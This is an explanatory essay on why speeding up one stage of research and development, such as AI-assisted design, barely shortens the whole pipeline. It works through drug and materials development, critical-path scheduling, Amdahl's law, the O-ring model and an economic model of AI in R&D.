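# Bottlenecks in Research and Development: Why Speeding Up One Stage Barely Shortens the Whole

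## What are the stages of research and development, and what makes one of them a bottleneck?

Research and development (R&D) turns an idea into something people can use, such as a medicine, an alloy or a battery. It usually happens in stages. Someone proposes a compound, others make a sample and test it, engineers learn to produce it in quantity, and in many industries a regulator has to approve it before anyone may sell it. Each stage has to deliver its result before the next can finish. The bottleneck is the stage that limits the speed or output of the whole process, so improving the other stages helps little.

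AI helps most easily with the early stages, which consist of reading, calculating and proposing ideas, while the later stages involve patients, furnaces and inspectors. Drug and materials development are two well-described examples of how the early and late stages fit together.

### From a target to an approved drug

A drug project usually begins with a target, which is a molecule in the body (most often a protein) whose activity researchers want to change because they think it contributes to a disease. *Trained Immunity* (van Puffelen, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), a guide for scientists new to drug development, lists target identification as the first stage of a process that typically takes 10 to 15 years.

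The next stage is the search for a molecule that acts on the target. Chemists screen many compounds for "hits", which show some of the wanted effect, and turn the best of them into "leads". They then make altered versions of each lead, looking for one that binds more tightly and causes fewer side effects. This step, called lead optimisation, already includes animal experiments and software that predicts how the body will absorb and distribute the compound, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *The Drug Development Continuum, Preclinical to Market Access*. At the end the team picks one candidate, often with a second in reserve.

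The candidate then goes through safety tests in cell cultures and in rodents, dogs and primates. One standard screen checks whether it blocks hERG, a potassium channel in the heart, because blocking it may harm the heart. In *Step 2*, a public guide to this preclinical research, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires laboratories to follow "good laboratory practice", a set of minimum standards for staff, equipment and written protocols.

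Before the first human trial, the drug's sponsor, usually a company, must file an application with the FDA, which has 30 days to review it. Three phases of trials follow, and the FDA's *Step 3* gives their usual sizes. Phase 1 looks for a safe dose in 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests the drug in up to several hundred patients and gives the first real indication of whether it works, although the FDA warns that such trials are too small to prove a benefit. Phase 3 tests for that benefit in 300 to 3,000 patients, often against the existing treatment. If the results are still good, the sponsor submits all its data and the FDA decides whether the drug can be sold.

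These divisions are partly legal. Sullivan and Gold (2024) point out in *Exploring regulatory flexibility to create novel incentives to optimize drug discovery* that the stages correspond to safety and efficacy benchmarks set by regulations. A company cannot merge or skip stages just because it has become very good at designing molecules.

### From a predicted compound to a material in use

Materials development has no equivalent of the three trial phases, but it has about as many stages. Researchers first predict, by calculation or by analogy with known compounds, that some arrangement of atoms will be stable and useful. A chemist then has to synthesise it, which may be impossible. If the synthesis succeeds, the laboratory measures the material's properties, such as strength, conductivity and resistance to heat. Scale-up turns the laboratory procedure into a reliable production process.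 Qualification produces the evidence that the material meets its requirements in service, and in certification the authority accepts that evidence. Designers build the material into products only after certification.

The National Science and Technology Council's *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011), which launched a US government programme to speed this up, divides the same process into seven stages: discovery, development, property optimisation, systems design and integration, certification, manufacturing, and deployment. It puts manufacturing after certification, whereas the shorter list puts scale-up before qualification. In practice, production and approval overlap, because tests on a few grams made in a laboratory are weak evidence about tonnes made in a factory.

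Different teams at different institutions often handle each stage, with few chances to pass back what they learn. The council estimated that a material takes 10 to 20 years to go from initial research to first use. Its example was the lithium-ion battery, a laboratory concept in the mid-1970s that reached wide use only in the late 1990s. According to an article in The Bridge, the magazine of the US National Academy of Engineering, maturing even a new member of a familiar class of materials can take up to a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars, because users want certification, databases, standards and supply chains along with the material itself.

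### Four meanings of "faster research"

People who say research has become faster may mean any of four things. Cycle time is the calendar time from the start of a project to its usable result. Throughput is the number of finished results per year across all projects. Cost per success is total spending, failures included, divided by the number of results that work. Quality is how good those results are, such as how well a drug treats a disease or how long an alloy lasts.

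The four are often mixed together. The National Science and Technology Council wanted materials "at least twice as fast" and "at a fraction of the cost", and also hoped that more of them would reach the market. A stage that limits one of these three aims may not affect another.

An imaginary laboratory develops protective coatings. Designing a coating takes a month, and the designers can work on many at once. Making a sample takes two weeks in the laboratory's only furnace, which holds one sample at a time. An ageing test then takes twelve months in a chamber with room for 100 samples. One coating in thirteen passes. The laboratory spends $1.3 million a year, a figure held fixed for simplicity.

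| Change | Cycle time | Coatings tested per year | Passes per year | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 months | 26 | 2 | $650,000 |
| Design takes a day | about 12.5 months | 26 | 2 | $650,000 |
| Second furnace | 13.5 months | 52 | 4 | $325,000 |
| Ageing test takes six months | 7.5 months | 26 | 2 | $650,000 |
| Twice as many designs pass | 13.5 months | 26 | 4 | $325,000 |

The ageing test takes up most of the cycle time but doesn't limit throughput, because about three quarters of the chamber is empty. The furnace limits throughput, though it takes up only two weeks of the cycle time. Making design about thirty times faster barely improves cycle time or throughput. Better designs halve the cost per pass but don't bring any single coating to market sooner.

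The table has no column for quality, which can get worse as the other measures improve. A coating might pass a six-month test and then peel in month nine. The laboratory would then have a shorter cycle time but a worse product, and might not discover the problem until customers complained.

### Serial work, parallel work and the critical path

In the coating laboratory every step waits for the one before it. This is serial work, and its durations add up. Most real projects also contain parallel work, which can go on at the same time. The FDA's application for human trials, for instance, has to include animal safety data, manufacturing information and a plan for the trial. If all three start together, and the animal studies take nine months, the manufacturing work six and the trial plan two, the application is ready after nine months. Finishing the manufacturing work in one month would save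 no time. Cutting the animal studies from nine months to four would save only three months, because the manufacturing work would still take six.

Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, turned this reasoning into a method while working with the chemical company DuPont. They drew a project as a network of arrows, each arrow a job with a duration, joined at points they called events. If *y*(*i*,*j*) is the duration of the job that leads from event *i* to event *j*, the earliest time at which event *j* can happen is

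*t*(*j*) = the largest value of *t*(*i*) + *y*(*i*,*j*) over all jobs that lead into *j*,

with the project starting at time zero. Working forward through the network gives the earliest possible finish. Working backward from that finish gives the latest time at which each event can happen without delaying the project. A job with no room between the two is critical, and any delay to it delays the whole project by a comparable amount. The critical path is the unbroken chain of such jobs from start to finish, or, as the GAO's *Ten Best Practices* defines it for auditors of US government projects, the path of longest duration. Every other job has some "float", time by which it can slip without harm.

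The first full test covered the construction of a $10 million chemical plant. Only about 10% of the jobs were critical. Of 156 design and delivery constraints, seven were critical, and the company's ordinary schedulers had missed three of those seven. Kelley and Walker calculated that the company could finish two months earlier, for 1% more in direct costs, by hurrying only the critical jobs. Hurrying every job would be wasteful because about nine tenths of them were not delaying the project. Shortening any one critical job also helps only up to a point, since other paths become critical as the project gets shorter.

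The method suits a chemical plant better than a laboratory. It assumes that each job, once done, stays done, but when a drug fails in Phase 2, its developers must return to the chemistry or the biology, or end the project. In research, the longest path through the plan therefore gives only the minimum time, which assumes that everything works at the first attempt. Kelley and Walker recognized part of this problem. When durations were uncertain, they found it hard even to define how critical a job was, and they called the difficulty partly philosophical.

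### Why a stage is slow

A stage can be slow for four reasons, and each needs a different remedy, so knowing which stage is the bottleneck is not enough to know how to speed it up.

Sometimes the physical process itself takes time. A tumour may take months or years to grow back, and a turbine alloy creeps over thousands of hours. Kelley and Walker gave every job a "crash duration", the shortest time it could take regardless of spending. To get under such a limit, researchers need a different measurement that predicts the slow outcome early. This has been hard to find for materials. The National Science and Technology Council observed in 2011 that researchers could measure atomic vibrations over picoseconds (trillionths of a second) but could not use them to predict how a material would wear over years.

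A shortage of capacity is easier to fix, because money can usually buy more. The schedule for one DuPont project required 27 mechanics when only 8 were available, and working within that limit lengthened the critical path by about 20%. Furnaces, electron microscopes, trial sites and eligible patients can also run short, though money can't increase the number of patients with a rare disease.

Failed candidates also slow development. By the FDA's figures, only about a third of drugs that enter Phase 2 move on to Phase 3. Each failure uses up months or years of testing, and the replacement has to start at an earlier stage. Extra capacity lets a company test more candidates at once, but reducing failures requires choosing better candidates earlier or using tests that expose bad ones sooner.

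Finally, rules may require evidence that takes time to gather, and it is up to whoever writes the rules to reduce that delay. The FDA long expected two large controlled trials before approval. In February 2026, two senior FDA officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that the default was now one such trial, backed by other kinds of confirmatory evidence. The change reduced the evidence required, though not the time drugs take to work. How much time this saves depends on the critical path. A company that would have run its two trials one after the other saves years, while one that would have run them at the same time mostly saves money and needs fewer patients.

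A single stage can be slow for all four reasons at once. A Phase 3 trial has to wait for the disease to run its course, recruit enough patients, and satisfy a regulator, and it may show that the drug does not work. Removing one of these obstacles leaves the rest in place, which is a good reason to distrust any single number for how much a new tool "speeds up trials".

### If ideas become cheap

*The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares drug development to seven lanes of traffic feeding one slow toll booth. If AI makes ideas and designs cheaper and faster to produce, the cars speed up but still wait in the same queue for Phase 2. The analogy blurs two of the causes of delay. A queue at a toll booth is a shortage of capacity, and a second booth would clear it. But Pearlman's complaint is that the drug "still has to work in the body", and more booths would not help with that. Choosing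 better drugs would help, if AI can do that.

As of October 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* listed no drug discovered or designed by AI with full FDA approval. The nearest, zasocitinib, was due for a decision in early 2027, and people in the industry dispute whether it counts as an AI drug, since its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. The lack of approvals proves little so far. Developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years, most of it after the design stage, so a molecule that AI designed in an afternoon in 2022 could well still be in trials.

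## How much time is saved when only one stage gets faster?

If a task takes one year of a twelve-year project, doing it instantly saves one year. Once the task takes only a day, making it a thousand times faster saves less than a day. The formula for this limit comes from computing, where engineers in the 1960s disagreed about whether to build machines with many processors.

Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued for a single fast processor. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed went on "data management housekeeping", a share that had hardly changed in ten years. These steps seemed to have to run in sequence, so extra processors could not share them. A specialised machine might halve the housekeeping, but would almost certainly not cut it to a third. Amdahl put the upper limit for parallel machines at five to seven times the speed of a sequential one. The paper has no equations,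 but simple arithmetic gives the same range. If everything else takes no time, the job runs five times faster when housekeeping shrinks from 40% of the original work to 20%, and about seven times faster when it shrinks to 14%.

The general version is Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes one unit of time and one stage takes a fraction *f* of it. When that stage becomes *s* times faster, it takes *f*/*s*. The other stages still take 1 − *f*, which is the serial fraction. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speedup:

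speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *f*/*s* shrinks towards zero, so the overall speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − *f*). Speeding up a stage that takes a fifth of the total time can make the whole process at most 1.25 times as fast, and speeding up one that takes half can make it at most twice as fast.

### A 120-month project

A hypothetical project takes 120 months: 6 for ideas, 6 for design, 24 for laboratory work, 24 for scale-up, 48 for trials or qualification, and 12 for approval. Each stage starts only when the previous one is finished.

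| Change | New length | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas 100 times faster | 114.1 months | 1.05 |
| Ideas and design both 100 times faster | 108.1 months | 1.11 |
| Trials 1.5 times faster | 104 months | 1.15 |
| All stages before the trials take no time | 60 months | 2 |

Even a modest speedup in the trials saves more time than a hundredfold speedup in ideas and design together. Running the trials about 14% faster would save six months, the same as getting ideas instantly. Returns also diminish quickly within a stage. Generating ideas ten times faster saves 5.4 months, and going from ten times to a hundred times faster saves only about 16 more days.

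### How much of research can AI speed up?

The answer depends on *f*, the faster stage's share of the total time, and most published values of *f* are guesses. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a biomedical project. Doing both 100 times faster would then save less than 5% of the time. Much of the rest is spent on things AI hardly affects, such as waiting 12 to 18 months for a grant or breeding mice with the right genes. As an example of what does help, Blekhman gives Capable, a startup that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. AI drug design is only one of the six parts of its platform, and much of the speed comes from rapid synthesis, an in-house mouse laboratory, pre-approved protocols and vets on standby.

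Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI can address perhaps 30% of what holds back commercial aviation and 90% of what holds back pure mathematics. Those shares would limit the overall speedup to about 1.4 times in aviation and 10 times in mathematics. Duraisamy says the shares could change once AI crosses some threshold, and then neither limit would hold.

In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) supposes, for illustration, that writing design code takes 20% of the time needed to get a chip-design change accepted. If AI writes the code 20 times faster, the whole process becomes 1.235 times faster. Even if writing the code took no time, the process would be only 1.25 times faster. Wang also supposes that design becomes four times faster and verification twice as fast, with smaller gains elsewhere. Under these assumptions, a project that runs all the way to a tested,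 qualified chip becomes only about 1.5 times faster, mainly because fabrication hardly changes. Software companies report gains of up to 50 times on selected chip-design tasks, but Wang warns that none of their figures measures the schedule of a whole chip.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, treats human judgement as the serial fraction. An AI system can handle routine decisions, but a person has to make those that are too new for it to predict what the user wants. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is new insight, the maximum speedup is tenfold. Liang says this matches a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which the paper describes as a century of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. The match is loose, since a tenfold speedup would still take ten years, and finishing in five would require a novel share of 5% or less. The 90:10 split is an assumption that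 the paper's simulations can't test, because they run the model on chosen numbers. Liang also leaves out physical delays such as clinical trials, which is a serious omission for a forecast about biology.

The nearest thing to a measurement comes from Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* They asked eight biomedical researchers how long each task had taken in a published project they had led. Reading and forming ideas took 53 of the 579 total months, or about 9%, so even if these tasks took no time, the work overall would go at most 1.10 times as fast. Blekhman's 5% is therefore a reasonable guess.

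But AI can do more than read and suggest ideas. In the same answers, reading, ideas, experimental design, data analysis, interpretation and writing took 293 months, about half the total. If all of those went 100 times faster, while experiments, ethics approval and publication took as long as before, the projects would take about half as long. Much of the disagreement about AI and research is about which tasks belong in *f*. The data are limited, because only eight people answered, they did so from memory, and all the projects had been published in a good journal, so the survey leaves out projects that failed.

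Hebenstreit and colleagues also worked through a hypothetical 36-month project with 24 months of mental work and 12 of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months were biological waiting time that nothing could shorten. With mental work 100 times faster and the other laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, and the waiting time's share of it rises from 8% to 83%. Both speedups come from some of the best results reported for individual tasks, and seven of the eight researchers thought the speedup for running experiments was too high.

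### When stages overlap

Amdahl's law adds up the stages, so it applies only when they run one after another. If the hypothetical project did its 24 months of scale-up during the trials, it would take 96 months, and scale-up would no longer be on the critical path. The fraction *f* therefore has to be a stage's share of the critical path rather than its share of the total work, which can be much larger.

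This can make a fast tool look better than it is. Wang points out that faster design code doesn't change the finishing date if the old code was already waiting for review. It also means a team can save time without speeding up any task if it starts checking the first parts of a design while still working on the rest.

### Doing more in the same time

Another assumption is that the amount of work stays fixed. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that almost nobody uses computers that way. When engineers get a more powerful machine, they simulate a beam or a fluid in finer detail and wait about as long as before. Gustafson argued that it would be more realistic to hold the running time fixed and let the problem grow.

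Gustafson had results from a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. In three engineering programs, the serial part took 0.4% to 0.8% of the time. Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to somewhere between 110 and 200. Gustafson's team reported 1,016 to 1,021, because they had enlarged the problems to suit the machine and compared it with the time one processor would need for the same enlarged problem. If *s*′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, *p*′ is the rest and *N* is the number of processors, the formula becomes

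scaled speedup = *s*′ + *p*′ × *N*

*Amdahl's law for predicting the future of multicores considered harmful* (Juurlink and Meenderinck, 2012) makes the same objection to forecasts about chips with several processors.

Research teams can also use a faster tool to do more work in the same time. In the 120-month project, they could still spend six months on ideas but examine 100 times as many. By Gustafson's measure, they would do almost six times as much work (0.95 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95), but the project would still take 120 months and deliver one product. A finer simulation is usually useful in itself, whereas a longer list of ideas helps only if it contains a better idea and the team can identify it.

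*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 American and British researchers. The researchers reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, but nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing.

### Fewer rounds of testing

The assumption that matters most for AI is that a faster stage leaves the slow stages unchanged. Research often goes in loops. A team designs something, tests it, learns from the result and designs again. If there are *n* rounds, and each takes *d* days of design and *t* days of testing, the total is

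*T* = *n* × (*d* + *t*)

A project that needs 20 rounds, each with one day of design and 20 days of testing, takes 420 days. Making design instant would save 20 days. Better designs that halved the number of rounds would save 210 days, even if each design still took a day.

Amdahl's law still holds within each round, where design takes less than 5% of the time. But avoiding a round also avoids its 20 days of testing, so the 1.05 ceiling on speedup no longer applies to the whole project. Avoiding rounds is the main way a fast stage can shorten slow ones. With ten rounds, the team could even spend 22 days on each design and still finish in 420 days. So a tool that produces a design in a minute may be most useful if the team spends the rest of the day having it compare thousands of alternatives.

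In some real loops, the stages differ even more in length than in this one. Ryu's *Toward accelerating DMT cycle with AI* describes a protein that took 10 minutes to design, in a field where one round of screening takes two to three weeks. Designing that protein faster would save at most 10 minutes, while avoiding a round of screening would save at least two weeks.

A study of simulated catalysts allows a rough comparison between speeding up short tasks and speeding up a long one. In *By how much can closed-loop frameworks accelerate computational materials discovery?*, Kavalsky, Hegde and colleagues (2022) timed a researcher setting up and processing the simulations by hand, then timed software doing the same tasks. The software was 20 to 1,000 times faster, but the tasks had taken the researcher only 2 to 16 minutes each, while the simulations took days. Better starting guesses and automatic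 job management cut each simulation from about 72 hours to 20. That saving includes an estimate of how long finished jobs had waited for someone to notice them.

Kavalsky and colleagues also let a machine-learning model choose which catalyst to examine next. In a test on about 300 catalysts with known properties, it found all 33 that met the target about three times faster than random selection did. Multiplying this by the gain from shorter simulations gives roughly the tenfold speedup they reported for the whole search. Better choices therefore contributed almost as much as all the improvements to the simulations, while the thousandfold gains on small tasks added very little. Experienced chemists would probably have beaten random selection too, as the team acknowledges, so the threefold gain is likely an overestimate. The search also didn't require anyone to make a catalyst in a laboratory,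 where a round can take far longer.

A tool can't remove a round of testing if it can't predict the result. If a compound is toxic for a reason that appears nowhere in the training data, the team learns this only from the test and has to run another round. A tool that gives wrong predictions with high confidence could also add rounds. Hebenstreit's group left out AI that reduces the number of experiments because its effect is so hard to estimate. Their figures therefore cover only the time saved by doing the same experiments faster.

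In chip-making, a single extra round can add months to a project. When a manufactured chip has a serious fault, engineers may have to correct the design and make the chip again, which they call a respin. Wang cites a 2021 industry figure that fabricating a wafer takes about 12 weeks on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. In a 2024 survey that Wang also cites, only 14% of chip projects reported success with the first manufactured version. An extra month of checking before fabrication would lengthen the design stage, but it would shorten the project overall if it reliably prevented a respin. Wang has no evidence yet that AI tools prevent respins.

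## When does one poor stage cancel the strength of the others?

A project's length is the sum of the time its stages take, so a slow stage adds only its own months. Quality often works more like multiplying, and one very poor stage can ruin the work of all the others. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch because cold had caused one kind of component to malfunction, the rubber seals called O-rings. The crew died even though thousands of other components worked. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) named an economic model after the seals.

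In the O-ring model, making a product takes *n* tasks. Each task has a quality *q* between 0 and 1, which is the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after someone has done the task. A *q* of 0.95 can mean that the task always leaves a small flaw that costs 5% of the value. It can also mean that the task goes perfectly 95% of the time and makes the product worthless the other 5%. If mistakes in different tasks are independent, and leaving out Kremer's term for equipment,

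expected output = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ × output when every task goes perfectly

A hypothetical research project with seven stages, each at 0.9, gives these results:

| Quality of the seven stages | Overall quality |
|---|---|
| All at 0.9 | 0.48 |
| One at 0.99, six at 0.9 | 0.53 |
| One at 0.3, six at 0.9 | 0.16 |
| One at 0.3, six perfect | 0.30 |
| All at 0.99 | 0.93 |

If seven stages each have a quality of 0.9, their product is about 0.48, so the project loses more than half its value. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so a stage at 0.3 limits the whole project to 0.3, much as the serial fraction limits the speedup in Amdahl's law. A month saved in design is still saved however long the trials take, but a better design loses most of its value if a later stage is poor. Raising one stage from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.048 to the overall quality when the other six are at 0.9,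 but only 0.016 if one of those six is at 0.3.

In Kremer's example, if the quality of both machine maintenance and accounting halved across an economy, output would fall by 75%. The benefit from improving any other task would also fall by 75%, so these bottlenecks would give people less reason to train for other tasks.

When the stages' scores are multiplied together, improving any stage by 10% raises the result by 10%. The weakest stage is attractive because it has the most room to improve. If the maximum score is 1, a stage at 0.9 can improve by only 11%, while a stage at 0.3 could more than triple. But if nobody knows how to improve the weakest stage, the money may do more good elsewhere.

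The order of the stages matters too. Kremer describes Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. A mistake near the end wastes more work than one at the start, so in this version of the model the most skilled people do the last steps. That depends on someone noticing early mistakes before the later work is done, but in drug development a mistake in the first stage can stay hidden until the last stage.

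### A good molecule for the wrong target

Merck's Alzheimer's drug verubecestat is an example. According to the amyloid hypothesis, clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid-β start a process that kills neurons. The enzyme BACE1 helps cut this fragment from a larger protein, so blocking BACE1 should reduce amyloid and might slow the disease. *Further analyses of the safety of verubecestat* describes the drug as the first BACE1 inhibitor to reach late-stage trials in Alzheimer's patients.

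Verubecestat lowered amyloid-β in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord by up to 90%, as intended, according to *History and progress of hypotheses and clinical trials for Alzheimer’s disease*, but it didn't help patients. *New treatments in Alzheimer’s disease* summarises a trial in which 1,958 people with mild or moderate disease took one of two doses or a placebo. The trial ended five months early because neither dose did better than the placebo on tests of thinking or daily activities. The patients on the drug also had more side effects, including falls and suicidal thoughts. *The neuroprotective effects of targeting key factors of neuronal cell death* reports that in a second trial, in people at an earlier stage of the disease, those who took the drug did worse than those on placebo.

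In the O-ring model, a target with a quality of zero makes the output zero. A more potent molecule would only have blocked the wrong enzyme more thoroughly. The trials don't prove that amyloid is harmless, since BACE1 also acts on many other proteins, and animal studies had suggested that blocking it could itself impair thinking. Either way, better chemistry would not have fixed the problem. The model doesn't count the knowledge that the failed trials produced.

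### When machines take over some of the steps

In the O-ring model, the tasks that people still do can limit the gains from partial automation. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, describe a "focus" mechanism that partly offsets this limit. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker spends the freed time on the rest and does them better.

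Suppose a researcher splits a 40-hour week equally among five tasks and does each at a quality of 0.8. Multiplying these gives an overall quality of 0.33. Software then takes over two of the tasks, also at 0.8. The researcher now has about 13 hours for each remaining task instead of 8, and their quality rises to 0.9. Overall quality rises 42%, to 0.47, although the software is no better than the researcher was. Counting tasks would not reveal this gain. Even software at 0.7 would raise overall quality slightly, to 0.36. But the researcher spends the 16 saved hours on the remaining tasks, so the laboratory can't also count them as a shorter cycle time.

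Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can spend more time on difficult diagnoses. Gans also applies the idea to Dario Amodei's remark that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. In Amdahl's law, that last 10% only limits the gain, but in the focus model people also put their freed effort into it. The extra effort helps only where attention improves quality. More careful thought might lead a team to a better target, but it can't correct a wrong target once the trial has started.

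The effect could also be smaller than the model suggests. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, points out that doing one task can make people better at related ones. Automating the first few such tasks may then add little or nothing, because people keep doing some of them to stay good at the others. A biologist who stops looking at raw microscope images, for instance, might get worse at designing the next experiment. To find out how often this outweighs the focus effect, Gans wants researchers to collect data, including on how people use their time before and after automation and how well they do the remaining tasks.

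Machines can also do several steps in a row, and then their errors compound. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies "AI chains", in which each step feeds the next and a person checks only the final output. If an AI system gets each step right 90% of the time, a ten-step chain succeeds only 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Small improvements in AI may therefore change little until long chains become reliable enough to use, and then firms may hand over many steps at once. Data on how people use AI fit the paper's model: a step was more likely to go to AI when the steps next to it did.

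A chain like this works best when the final check is quick. A person can read a report or run a program in minutes. If the final check is a clinical trial, each failed chain wastes years, so it makes sense to check the early steps separately even if AI usually gets them right.

### The case that only the best results matter

So far the argument treats research as a chain that breaks at its weakest point. In a 2023 essay on the blog Experimental History, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni disagrees, at least about science as a whole. He calls food safety a "weak-link problem", because one poisonous product can kill people however good the others are. He considers science a "strong-link problem", like music, where people listen to the songs they like and ignore the rest. Scientists dropped wrong theories such as phlogiston and the luminiferous ether, and kept the ones that explained the world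 better. On this view, a bad paper doesn't damage a good one the way a bad seal destroyed a shuttle.

If that is right, trying to prevent failures can do harm. Mastroianni estimates that peer review takes about 15,000 years of combined work every year, and reviewers are less likely to approve research that is new, risky or interdisciplinary. A filter that removes the worst research may therefore also remove some of the best. By the same reasoning, an AI tool that produced 999 useless hypotheses and one great one could be extremely valuable.

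Mastroianni's evidence that caution has hurt science is weaker than the argument itself. US government spending on science has grown about tenfold since 1956, after inflation, while discoveries seem to have become less disruptive. That apparent decline could have many causes. The essay also quotes Nobel laureates who doubt they could build the same careers today, including Peter Higgs, who thought no university would hire him. But laureates are people whose risky ideas worked, so their careers don't show how many other risky ideas would have failed.

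The essay also admits that bad ideas can waste resources, and that sorting good theories from bad ones can take longer than a lifetime. A drug company can't wait that long. Merck began its late-stage trials of verubecestat in 2012 and had to choose a target based on what researchers believed at the time. One reader commented under the essay that people who apply research rely on many ordinary findings, so average quality matters to them too. Both objections suggest that the strong-link view fits the long-run growth of knowledge better than it fits a project that has to use today's knowledge.

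### Many tries within a stage, one chain across stages

The two views can both be right, because they describe different parts of research. Kremer mentions an exception to the O-ring model: a plane with a second pilot as a backup. If each pilot alone has a 90% chance of landing safely, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them can do it is 99%. More generally, if each of *n* independent attempts has a probability *p* of success,

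chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Testing compounds is a strong-link case. A laboratory that tries 20 compounds, each with a 5% chance of working, has a 64% chance of at least one success, and one that tries 40 has an 87% chance. The failures cost money but don't make the successes less valuable, as long as the laboratory can tell them apart.

The successful compound then has to pass the next stage, and the chances of success at each stage multiply. Suppose the laboratory can afford one trial, which has a 30% chance of success. With 20 compounds, the laboratory has a 64% chance of finding one that works, so the overall chance is 19%. With 100 compounds it will almost certainly find one, but the overall chance rises only to 30%, and adding more compounds cannot raise it further. Paying for a second trial, with a second working compound, would raise it to about 50%. Extra compounds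 therefore help a great deal up to a point, after which the money does more good if spent on another trial.

Economists have combined weak and strong links in a similar way. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* models why some countries are so much richer than others. Each production chain in the model has weak links, but consumers can easily switch between finished products, so the most productive industries matter most. In the podcast episode *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin also suggest that O-ring logic is strongest for individual people, fairly strong for firms and weaker for whole economies. Benzell's example is spaceflight, where several launch systems with different weak links now compete. Similarly, a wrong target ruins one drug project, but another team may cure the disease with a different target.

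All this assumes that attempts fail independently, and often they don't. *Stepping closer to treating Alzheimer’s disease patients with BACE1 inhibitor drugs* lists five BACE1 inhibitors, from different companies, that were in trials in 2016. By July 2019 the companies had abandoned four of them, and the fifth, Eisai's elenbecestat, had not finished Phase 3, according to *History and progress of hypotheses and clinical trials for Alzheimer’s disease*. The five drugs were separate attempts at the chemistry, but they all relied on the same idea about the biology.

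Suppose five drugs each have an independent 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 83%. Now suppose all five act on the same target, which has a one-in-three chance of being right, and each drug has a 90% chance of working if it is. Each drug still has a 30% chance of success, but the chance that at least one works is only 33%. Even if an AI system designed a thousand molecules for that target, the chance couldn't exceed one in three. Testing one drug against each of five unrelated targets with the same odds would bring it back to 83%.

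## How much could AI raise the pace of research if some tasks stay slow?

A research team with slow experiments can often make up for part of the delay by choosing its experiments more carefully or learning more from each one. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this, because it assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of every task. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones built a model in which tasks can partly replace one another, to quantify what Dario Amodei calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". In the model, AI's effect depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how good they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

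### How the model combines tasks

A machine, in this model, is any research equipment from a microscope to an AI system. If there are *n* equally important tasks, and *r* is the amount of each that a team gets done,

pace of progress = constant × ((*r*₁^θ + *r*₂^θ + … + *r*ₙ^θ) / *n*)^(1/θ)

This is a kind of average in which θ (theta) sets how much the low values count. With θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, so a team could skip one task entirely and make up for it by doing more of another. With θ = −1 it is the harmonic average, which stays close to the low values. As θ goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the smallest value, so only the scarcest task matters.

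In the talk *AI in Research & Development*, Benjamin Jones (2026) gave the example of a team that does every task in cancer research with a productivity of one, then becomes infinitely productive at half of them. The ordinary average of one and infinity is infinity, but the harmonic average is only two.

Many economists describe the same property with the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − θ), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. A θ of −1 gives a σ of 0.5. Jones assumes θ is below zero, so σ is below one. Every task is then a weak link, because no amount of the other tasks can fully replace it.

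### What better machines are worth

Suppose machines suddenly become λ (lambda) times better at the tasks they already do. The team has a fixed budget and divides it among the tasks so as to make the fastest progress. If one unit of task *i* costs *c*ᵢ, the best the team can do is

pace = constant × budget / (average of *c*ᵢ^*b*)^(1/*b*), where *b* = θ/(θ − 1)

With the budget divided in this way, spending on each task is proportional to *c*ᵢ^*b*. The machine tasks therefore contribute a fraction *s* of the average, where *s* is the machines' share of research spending. When machines become λ times better, their tasks cost 1/λ as much, and their contribution shrinks from *s* to *s* × λ^(−*b*). The human tasks still contribute 1 − *s*. The pace of progress rises by a factor of

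gain = (1 − (1 − λ^(−*b*)) × *s*)^(−1/*b*)

Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in American and OECD statistics, so Benjamin Jones uses *s* = 1/3. With θ = −1, *b* is 0.5, and machines that are 10 times better multiply the pace of research by 1.68. Machines that are 100 times better multiply it by 2.04, and infinitely good machines multiply it by (2/3)^(−2) = 2.25.

Even that overstates AI's effect, because much of the non-labour third pays for buildings, materials and instruments. If AI becomes infinitely good at only half of the machine tasks, the pace rises by a factor of (5/6)^(−2) = 1.44.

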